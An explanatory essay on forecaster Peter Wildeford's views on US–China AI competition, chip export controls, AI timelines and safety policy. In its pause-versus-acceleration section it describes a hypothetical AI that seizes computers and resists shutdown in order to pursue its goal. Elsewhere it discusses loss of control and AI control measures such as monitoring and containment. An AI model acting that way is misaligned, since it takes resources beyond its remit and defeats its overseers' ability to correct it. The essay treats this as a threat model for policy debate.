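# Peter Wildeford on US–China AI Competition and AI Safety

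## Who is Peter Wildeford, and what does he expect from AI?

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and policy advocate in Washington, D.C. He thinks the United States should stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and also act against catastrophic risk from it. He thinks the country can do both, which sets him apart from both people who would halt AI development and people who would speed it up and drop most safety rules.

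A few terms recur throughout the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophic risk is the risk that people misusing AI, or AI acting against human intent, will cause harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches a capable human across most kinds of mental work, but forecasters define it differently, so their dates for it are hard to compare.

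### From data science to advocacy

Wildeford worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer. By 2023 he was co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies how donors can do the most good, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. For more than 14 years he has considered himself part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to help others.

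He also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies advanced AI and advises government on how to gain its benefits and reduce its risks. In 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI action plan, the institute proposed a council of specialists who could meet at short notice to assess a sudden AI threat to infrastructure or national security.

Wildeford is head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which does advocacy, mostly in Washington. According to the profile *Peter Wildeford* from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, the network builds bipartisan support for policies that "prepare America for AI superintelligence".

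Wildeford seems to have moved from the institute to the network in early 2026. AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford*, an AI discussion programme's guest page, lists him at the institute on 17 December 2025. Reletter's *The Power Law*, a directory entry for his newsletter from about March 2026, still lists him there, though such biographies are often out of date. He was at the network by April, when he gave the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*. Most of his published forecasts therefore come from his years at a think tank, while his current employer is a group that campaigns. He also takes sides in elections, and before a 2026 congressional primary in New York he asked readers to support Alex Bores, who had championed the RAISE Act, a state bill on frontier model safety.

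The newsletter may include views other than his, since Reletter lists two researchers from the institute, Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald, as co-authors.

Wildeford's standing as a forecaster rests largely on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and are scored on the results. MATS describes him as one of the site's top 20 forecasters. He likes to cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many political experts predicted no better than chance and that practised forecasters could often beat specialists in their own fields. That is a fair reason to listen to him, but he names geopolitics and elections as his specialities, and an election forecast can be checked within months. Nobody yet has a track record of predicting what AI will do over twenty years. For high-stakes questions, Wildeford prefers a small panel of forecasters and subject experts who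 estimate separately, discuss, and then revise.

### Why he calls AI "not a normal technology"

Wildeford argued in the April 2026 interview that AI is neither a bubble nor a "normal technology". The latter phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because firms and institutions are slow to adopt even very good inventions.

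His reasons go back at least to 2025, when he described two processes whose effects compound. Each month more companies adopt existing AI, while developers release more capable models, so a second wave of change arrives before the first has finished. He thought the US Bureau of Labor Statistics would miss this because its employment projections assume that technology will change at about its past pace. Because good programmers can build better AI, an AI that programs well might also help build its own successor, and that one the next, a feedback loop that electricity did not have. Wildeford said only that this loop might close, but he expected AI to change society more than the internet had in any case, "whether it takes years or decades".

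Wildeford is less reliable on jobs. He suggested in 2025 that the world now needed far fewer translators, and his interviewer replied that translators' employment in the United States seemed to have gone up. Wildeford conceded that when a service gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment rises, and that something similar had happened with bank tellers after cash machines arrived. Defenders of the "normal technology" view expect this kind of adjustment.

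In *AI is probably not a bubble* (October 2025), Wildeford compared spending on data centres with Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s. Thousands of investors lost fortunes in the crash of 1847, but the railways went on to power the country's industrialisation, so a crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that the technology had failed. He thought demand was real, since OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. He saw roughly a 30% chance that AI-heavy shares would fall by more than 20% within three years, and about a 55% chance of a milder course in which OpenAI renegotiates some of its deals while its models keep improving. The title is rather firmer than the text, in which he wrote that he did not know whether AI was a bubble.

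### The dangers he takes seriously

In 2025 Wildeford said AI poses about seven challenges, and he explained them by comparing AI to fire, which heats homes but also burns them down. One challenge is misuse, which he likened to arson. Attackers could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and terrorists could get help with chemical or biological weapons, because a model that can tutor a science student can also tutor someone who wants to create a disease.

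Wildeford also worries about losing control of AI, which could happen without anyone intending harm. AI systems are beginning to take actions on their own, and he expects those actions to grow more sophisticated until a rogue system becomes a real concern. In 2025 he did not think AI had reached that point, saying it had not yet managed to book him a hotel room, let alone take over the world. He also listed the theft or sabotage of American models by a hostile state, wars over AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and surprises that nobody had forecast. He treated job losses separately, as something society would have to manage even if all else went well.

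There was soon a real example of a cyberattack using AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign in which the attackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out intrusions as well as advise on them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Wildeford cited the attack that November. It counts against the view that a lead over China is enough to keep the United States safe, because the attackers used an American model and the American lead did not by itself stop them.

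The projects he has proposed to MATS fellows for 2026 mostly concern the theft of AI models and the loss of control over them. One is a government strategy to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and Wildeford's MATS page cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that no frontier company can yet keep out the most capable state attackers. Another is an accident investigator for AI, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Aircraft wreckage must be preserved by law and crash investigators can demand evidence, but an inquiry into a rogue AI depends on the voluntary cooperation of the company under investigation. He also wants someone to turn research on AI control (monitoring, logs that a model cannot alter, containment that developers test against the model itself)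 into standards that a government could require.

Wildeford thinks rules of this kind need not slow the country down. He said in 2025 that fire codes do not stop Americans from inventing new kinds of building, and do not let China win at building apartments. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but fire codes came out of long experience with fires. Nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligence, so whoever writes the first AI codes will have to guess at some of the hazards. Wildeford's answer is to have both rules that prevent foreseeable accidents and a team, like a fire brigade, ready for the others.

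### His forecasts

Wildeford forecasts AI in ranges rather than exact dates. In 2025, he said that anyone who claims to know the future of AI year by year does not know what they are talking about. He took a similar view of *AI 2027*, a scenario published that year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He called it excellent and meticulous, but also science fiction, because a story in which each event depends on the one before is very unlikely to come true as a whole. If each of ten steps is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

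In autumn 2025 he rejected the idea that AGI would arrive by 2027. He was 90% confident that the automation of science was 4 to 20 years away, or between late 2029 and late 2045. The start of that range falls in the first year of the next US president's term.

Wildeford relies a good deal on a measure from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR times how long human professionals take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". In early 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Wildeford welcomed the result but cautioned that the tasks were well defined and self-contained, and usually gave immediate feedback on whether an attempt had worked. Much real work is vague, involves other people, and gives no such feedback.

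The trend has since steepened. METR (2026) put the growth at about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which means a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The old rate would have given a factor of about 2.4. In the same note, METR warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measure, and that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone.

In *AI is probably not a bubble*, Wildeford wrote that an AI able to automate the whole economy "seems actually plausible" if current trends continue, and gave METR's trend as an example. A reader replied that software tasks are a narrow slice of the economy and that no employer would automate a job using a model that succeeds only 50% of the time. This objection seems right about the limits of what METR's chart can prove. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because a model that succeeds half the time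 today may succeed far more often a year later, though how quickly models will become reliable is still an open question.

In 2025, Wildeford called the year close to make-or-break. If AI agents became useful for everyday chores by the end of the year, and AI kept getting better at mathematics and science, he would expect rapid change. If not, he thought widespread effects on work might take decades. In software, the evidence points to rapid change. By October 2025, Wildeford judged that models could do a non-trivial amount of software engineers' work, and in late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

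80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. Wildeford's range for science leaves only about a 5% chance before late 2029, if he splits the remaining 10% evenly between the two ends. That makes him look more cautious than Metaculus users about the next few years, although automating science may well be a higher bar than Metaculus's definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts for when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) 2028, and the public 2037, and the later answers already look too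 slow.

He has applied the same thinking to forecasting, his own profession. In 2021 he wrote a Metaculus question on when an AI program would forecast better than the site's human users. The site's users later gave even odds that this would happen by 2031, and in 2025 Wildeford agreed that by about then he might have little left to add as a forecaster.

### Why the date matters

Data centre chips stay useful for several years, so one that an American company sells to China in 2026 could still be running in 2029 or 2030. If AI begins to automate science then, that sale will have helped decide who has the compute to take advantage of it, but if the change comes in 2045, the chip will have been scrapped long before. Timing matters for safety rules too, because Congress is slow to pass laws, and a new investigator of AI accidents would need staff, legal powers and some practice before a major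 accident happened.

Wildeford's policy does not require him to believe in the early date. He argued in 2025 that governments should prepare even for a 5% or 1% risk, just as people buckle their seat belts without expecting a crash. His 2026 work has a more urgent setting, though. In one exercise that MATS lists, the President is alarmed about superintelligence and has called the heads of the AI companies to an emergency meeting at the White House. The fellow has to write the decision memo, answering questions such as "how far ahead is China, actually?" and "what could we verify in 30 days?"

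An early date for superintelligence makes policy choices matter more, but it doesn't settle what they should be. In 2026, alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that the United States should ease its chip controls to build the trust a pause would require. Wildeford replied that China will agree to stop only if the alternative is a race it is losing.

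## Why does he want the United States to stay ahead, and why through chips?

Several of the dangers Wildeford lists come from a rival state, which might steal American models, attack American networks with AI or go to war over the technology. A rival with better AI could do more harm in each case, so these dangers are also a reason to want an American lead. He also has a commercial reason. In December 2025 he warned that large chip sales would give China all it needed to compete with American companies in AI and cloud computing. A lead might also allow more time for safety work and strengthen the American position in negotiations.

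Others who want the United States to stay ahead put more weight on the character of the Chinese government. In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. It added that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In his remarks on chip sales that December, Wildeford discussed only compute and competition.

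### How chips limit a country's AI

A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. It also needs chips to run experiments before training and to serve the model to customers afterward. A country with too few chips can still produce a good model, but its developers will run fewer experiments, train fewer models and serve fewer users.

Chips are easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers can change countries and publish their ideas, whereas advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of companies. IAPS, Wildeford's employer at the time, compared compute to oil and steel in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, arguing that it is scarce, concentrated and possible to control. Erich Grunewald published a post with the same title in The Power Law in September 2025, which Reletter lists with the subtitle "Computing power still determines who wins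 the AI race".

The United States does this through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and other countries. The limits on machines matter because they hold back Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, and they struggle to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and its chips are better.

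Wildeford reported in June 2025 that developers had trained only two notable models on Chinese chips. The count relies on what developers disclose, and a Chinese company that used smuggled Nvidia chips would be unlikely to disclose it, so dependence on American hardware may have been greater than the public record suggested. That August he published the post *Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has since built a model with Huawei's chips, and Brookings, another think tank, noted that it was much cheaper than comparable American models. This shows that Chinese chips can be used to build such a model, but the production figures support Wildeford on whether China can make enough of them.

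Some critics think this approach is out of date. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. Anthropic answers that better methods get more out of compute but do not replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. This seems right, but it leaves open how much compute is enough. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that there were 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. If Beijing concentrated enough of China's chips in one company, that company might match an American rival even though the country as a whole was far behind.

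### How far behind is China?

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. On METR's test of task length it scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February. Wildeford counted the months between the two releases and put China about eight months behind. The US government's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, also from November and published by NIST, is consistent with his estimate. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still lagged behind the leading American ones.

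Anyone can check a number like this, but its meaning changes with the pace of progress. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, an eight-month lead meant that American models could handle tasks a little over twice as long as Chinese models could. If it doubles every three and a half months, the same lead means tasks almost five times as long. The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when people tend to write about it, and it grows again as American companies release new models.

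Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* opened with the claim that the gap was under two months, excluding Claude Mythos. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February 2026, and that this alone made the true gap about six months. The commenter's figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about AI that helps build its successors, since a company can use a model for research long before selling it.

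Benchmarks also don't measure how widely a country can use its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of a compute total and China 12%. RAND argued that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest lets them experiment, serve customers and support several strong developers at once.

Part of China's AI capability comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from American models and smuggled hardware. They would rather ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A lab that relies on copying would slow down too, while one that relies on its own research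 would keep advancing. Wildeford's eight-month figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

Chinese models probably trail American ones by about six months in late 2026, though anything from four to nine is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Estimates fell after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and most likely six. By late November, people were describing a widening gap, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as the upper end. Wildeford's 2025 figure has held up well, even though he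 based it on one model and one test.

### The H20, the H200 and the B30A

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet American export limits. The H200 is about six times as powerful and belongs to Nvidia's previous generation of chips, which American developers still used widely in late 2025. According to reported specifications, the B30A would be half of a B300, Nvidia's flagship at the time, at half the price. It would have more than 12 times the processing performance of the H20.

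On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the US government. Wildeford objected at once, and thezvi collected his remarks in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He thought the sales would give China chips about two years ahead of what it could make, without doing much to slow its own chipmaking. In his view, America would be giving away a lot of its huge advantage in compute and getting only the 25% in return. He also wanted to know what Trump's promised national security conditions would be.

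He thought some chip sales were worse than others. Selling the H200 would be "way, way worse" than selling the H20, he wrote, and "way, way less bad" than selling the B30A. Estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposed the sales, help to explain this order. With H200s, a Chinese lab could build a training supercomputer as capable as an American one for about 50% more. With B30As, IFP put the extra cost at only about 20%, which the Chinese government could easily pay. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, on thezvi, gives IFP figures that range from a 31-fold American lead in compute, in the best case, to a small Chinese lead if Washington sold B30As without restraint. The last figure is an extreme case, but it shows why the quantity of chips sold matters as much as the type.

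The argument for selling is that American chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers would keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less money for research. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode on the H20, covers both points. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, backed the H200 decision as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank with corporate supporters, also argued that American firms need foreign sales to pay for the next generation of chips, and pointed to the $5.5 billion that Nvidia expected to lose from restrictions on the H20.

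On Huawei, Wildeford said only that the sales would not slow Chinese development much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained why. Beijing's drive for its own chips began long before the American restrictions, and it had signalled that it would make customers keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips to fill the gaps. If so, each H200 adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei. The revenue argument is also weak, because Nvidia could already sell every chip it made. Its shares rose only about 1.3% on the news.

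A better argument for selling, made by one of Mowshowitz's readers, is that trade gives both countries a reason to keep the peace. The reader pointed out that the American embargo on Japan came before Pearl Harbor. Wildeford has no recorded answer to this. The worry is serious because a policy meant to reduce catastrophic risk should count the risk of war with China, though it is hard to say how much a few billion dollars of chip sales would lower that risk.

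### What happened in 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming against them. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make for itself that year. Wildeford had warned about sales on roughly this scale.

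The chips did not arrive, at least at first. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). In April 2026, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just told the Senate that China had bought none. Lohn thought Beijing was protecting its chipmakers even if that meant shortages.

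This weakens the dependence argument, because China can't become dependent on chips it refuses to buy. It supports Wildeford's view that Beijing would press on with Huawei whatever Washington did. But it also means that the harm he predicted had not happened by April, and it leaves him to explain why China would turn down compute if compute decides so much. Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies had other ways to get American compute. Anthropic's paper cites a case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Training there was legal because American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad.

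Kimi K3 was a harder test for supporters of export controls. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had not expected a Chinese model to get so close to the American frontier for at least another six months. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The American lead had certainly shrunk, though Axios (2026) overstated the change in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*. Castro (2026) had argued a month earlier in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls were doing America more harm than good.

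The shortage still affects how Chinese companies do business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Chinese labs talk about their limited compute "all the time". Moonshot planned to release K3's weights for anyone to run, and Chan argues that this lets a company gain influence when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. DeepSeek had a similar problem with V4 earlier in the year, and the Council on Foreign Relations remarked that the model's low price hardly mattered if DeepSeek could not serve many customers. So far, the controls have more clearly limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models than how good their best models are.

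Wildeford's side can always say that China stays close because the controls leak. That may be true, but it makes the policy hard to prove wrong, because supporters can take a large gap as evidence that controls work and a small one as evidence that they need tightening. The way to test the claim is to close a leak and see whether the gap widens, which is roughly what Anthropic proposed in May. It wanted Washington to stop smuggling, restrict the use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking machines and punish distillation. Anthropic thought that if the United States and its allies did this, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

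That is ambitious, since most of Anthropic's range exceeds 14 months, the largest gap on Epoch AI's index since 2023. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants to stop them copying its models, so it stands to gain from its own proposal. Wildeford argues for much the same controls but has no recorded target for how many months ahead the United States should be.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had still not passed it by May, according to Anthropic's paper. In late November Ahmed listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. Wildeford's argument will have its best evidence yet if Chinese releases slow down as Washington cuts off such access, but his critics will have a much stronger case if the releases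 keep their pace on Huawei's chips.

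## How does he differ from those who would pause AI and those who would accelerate it?

Wildeford's argument for a lead over China assumes that the winner of the race can survive the AI it builds. People who want to halt AI development deny this, and many who want to speed it up think fears about survival are baseless.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it, so the United States would be no safer if it built one before China.

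They argue that developers cannot choose a model's goals exactly, because they train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, adds in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* that nobody can predict what goals a superintelligence would have, but almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate pi would do better with more computers, so it might hack other people's and later build its own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to end up consuming the Earth for materials, killing humanity as a side effect.

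*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, is a little less certain than the book's title. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would plan on it. Kraus (2025) was less convinced in his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

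Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that countries should back it with military force and, as a last resort, be ready to bomb data centres, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons. The treaty would bind both America and China, though critics often describe pause advocates as wanting America to stop while China carries on. PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause", under a treaty that China would also have to sign. It has made this position less clear by saying on its website that individual countries can and should act right now.

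Other proposals are milder. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and others called late in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor.

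### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, set out the opposite view in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no motive to kill anyone because it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI worldwide, and he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder.

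Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and pause advocates should count them. His argument about motives is weaker. In PauseAI's example, a machine set on calculating pi has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't evolve and doesn't fear death, because it can't calculate anything once it is off.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) adopted much of the accelerationist programme. It called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome regulation. But it also contained safety measures that Andreessen's essays did not. The government would fund research into how models work internally and how to control them, test frontier models for national security risks, prepare for AI incidents, and tighten screening of synthetic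 DNA orders. It would also enforce the chip controls more strictly.

For Wildeford, the plan's main gap is that it put few duties on the developers of frontier models. It mostly had the government study risks and test models in partnership with companies. President Trump's tone has not softened much since. In July 2026, he said of AI that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).

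Companies have helped spread this way of talking. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir cited the Chinese threat when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A company can profit from a true warning, and Wildeford gives a similar one himself. But it is worth checking whether the people who give it also support measures that would cost them sales.

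### What Wildeford would require

Wildeford answered Yudkowsky and Soares within days of their book's release, in a post that turned their claim into a question, *If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?* In the subtitle listed in the archive of his newsletter, The Power Law, he writes that anyone who isn't "at least a little doomy" about AI is not paying attention. This is a serious view of the danger, but it is far from their near-certainty.

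Much of the disagreement about policy follows from this difference. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, it doesn't matter which country builds it first. If the risk is close to zero, safety rules are mostly a burden. Someone who thinks the risk is real but far from certain has reason to care both who builds it and how carefully.

Wildeford's list of measures for American companies begins with some that accelerationists might accept, such as protecting models from foreign spies. The projects he proposes to MATS fellows would add the accident investigator and binding standards for AI control. He also supported Alex Bores, who championed New York's RAISE Act. That law and its Californian counterpart, SB 53, mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for dangers such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and tell the government what they find.

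The accident investigator could be the most far-reaching of these. Wildeford wants a fellow to study the powers of three agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board, the Chemical Safety Board and the Federal Aviation Administration. The first two investigate accidents and make recommendations, while the FAA can ground a type of aircraft until its maker fixes it, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. An AI agency with that power could stop the use of one dangerous model while the rest of the industry carried on. He doesn't say in that proposal which of the three he would copy.

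He also differs from hawks who would give the government whatever it asks for in the name of national security. In February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract, label it a "supply chain risk", and compel it under the Defense Production Act. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford wrote that the Pentagon had "a legitimate principle, and a terrible strategy for enforcing it". A country that wants to stay ahead should hesitate to cripple one of its leading developers, and Wildeford pointed out that Claude was the only frontier AI known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

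It is less clear whether Wildeford would ever support a general halt. A halt is not among the projects he lists for MATS, but one of them is a memo for a President who fears that humanity could be "permanently out of the driver's seat", and it would be odd for that memo to omit stopping as an option. In 2026 he replied to alesziegler that China will stop only if it is losing, which also implies that American strength might achieve a mutual stop. He seems open to a halt only if it binds China, but he has no recorded position on what evidence of danger would make him call for one.

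### Two races

Mark Beall offered a way to reconcile racing with restraint in his June 2025 testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He distinguished two races. The first is to use AI in the economy and the armed forces, and he wanted the United States to win it. The second is to build superintelligence, which both countries could lose if neither can control the result.

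Beall, now Wildeford's colleague, is President of Government Affairs at the AI Policy Network and was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center (FAS, *President of Government Affairs, AI Policy Network*). *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip the three made to China that spring to discuss the loss of control over AI. Wildeford was still at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy when Beall testified, and there is no record of him endorsing Beall's distinction. It fits Wildeford's policies well enough, since he wants American companies to win customers and the government to prepare for superintelligence.

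China appears to be competing mainly in the first race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to limits on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander described a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China would accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He argued that this makes sense only for a government that doesn't really believe in superintelligence.

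That may be changing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If they start to take superintelligence seriously too, the United States will have a rival in the second race as well.

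The distinction is also hard to apply in practice because the two races use the same chips and often the same models. An AI that writes software for a bank can also write software for the team training its successor. A government that wanted to win one race and stay out of the other would have to draw a line between them, perhaps at a certain size of training run or at AI that does research without human direction. Companies would then have a strong incentive to work just short of that line.

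Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, rejects the idea that America could stay out of the second race. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. If so, America can safely stay out only if China does too.

### How much of the lead would safety cost?

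Accelerationists say that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Alexander tried to quantify this in the same November 2025 essay. He began with compute, estimating that America had about ten times as much as China and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated what the rules under discussion would cost. He thought METR spent about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, about $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most 0.1% of that. People at AI companies told him the real figure would be about ten times higher, or 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates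 to ask for next.

If costs rise 2%, the same budget buys a model 1/1.02 times the size. America's tenfold advantage would shrink to 10/1.02, or about 9.8 times. Alexander's figures also allow an estimate in months, if multiplying compute by a given factor is always worth the same number of months.

| Added cost of training | Compute advantage left | Lead lost, if tenfold compute is worth 1–2 years |
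|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| Ten rules at 10% each | 3.9 times | 5–10 months |

The last row is close to a case Alexander raised himself. He conceded that ten such rules could change the outcome of a close race if his estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. But the result hardly depends on his starting figure. RAND's 2025 shares of world compute, 77% for the US and 12% for China, imply a US advantage of about 6.4 times, and a 2% cost would lower that only to 6.3.

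Delay is a bigger problem for the estimate than money. Suppose a rule makes a company delay each new model for a month of tests. The tests might cost almost nothing, but a month is a sixth of the six-month lead that American models probably have now. The damage would be smaller if the company could train its next model during that month, and larger if the rule also stopped work inside the company. Wildeford's proposals could allow that work or stop it, depending on how Congress wrote them.

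Alexander also left out protecting model weights from the best state hackers, which may be the most expensive item on Wildeford's list. It would probably cost a good deal more than a testing team, but it would protect the lead directly, since a Chinese agency that stole a frontier model's weights could close the gap within hours.

Alexander thought safety rules might even help America against China. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder, and a modest rule now could prevent one passed in a panic after a disaster. He worried more about laws that burden AI's users. Colorado's 2024 law required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, which could slow adoption, the race China is trying hardest to win.

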